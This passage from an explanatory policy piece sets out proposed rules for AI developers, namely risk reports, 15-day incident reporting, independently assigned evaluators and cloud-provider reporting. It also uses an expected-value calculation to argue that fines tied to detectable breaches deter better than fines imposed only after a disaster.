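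The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes reporting rules that Anthropic has proposed. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days. They would also have to hire independent evaluators, assigned through a system meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. If AI compute were separated from AI models, cloud companies should have to report incidents too, because the developer may not know about a break-in at the data centre. The law would also need one definition of an incident. Otherwise, a company with better monitoring would look more dangerous, just as utilities with better outage records looked less reliable.

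Computing contracts could let a developer postpone some payments while it fixes a serious flaw that an independent evaluator has confirmed. No electricity rule in the record works quite like this. The idea follows from the delayed-launch example. It would fail if developers used minor flaws as an excuse not to pay.

Penalties work best when they apply to breaches that inspectors can find. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a developer $50 million. If inspectors would discover this half the time, a fine of more than $100 million would remove the profit, and a large developer could pay it. If the government instead imposed fines only after a disaster, and skipping the test raised the chance of a disaster by only 1 in 10,000, the fine would have to exceed $500 billion.
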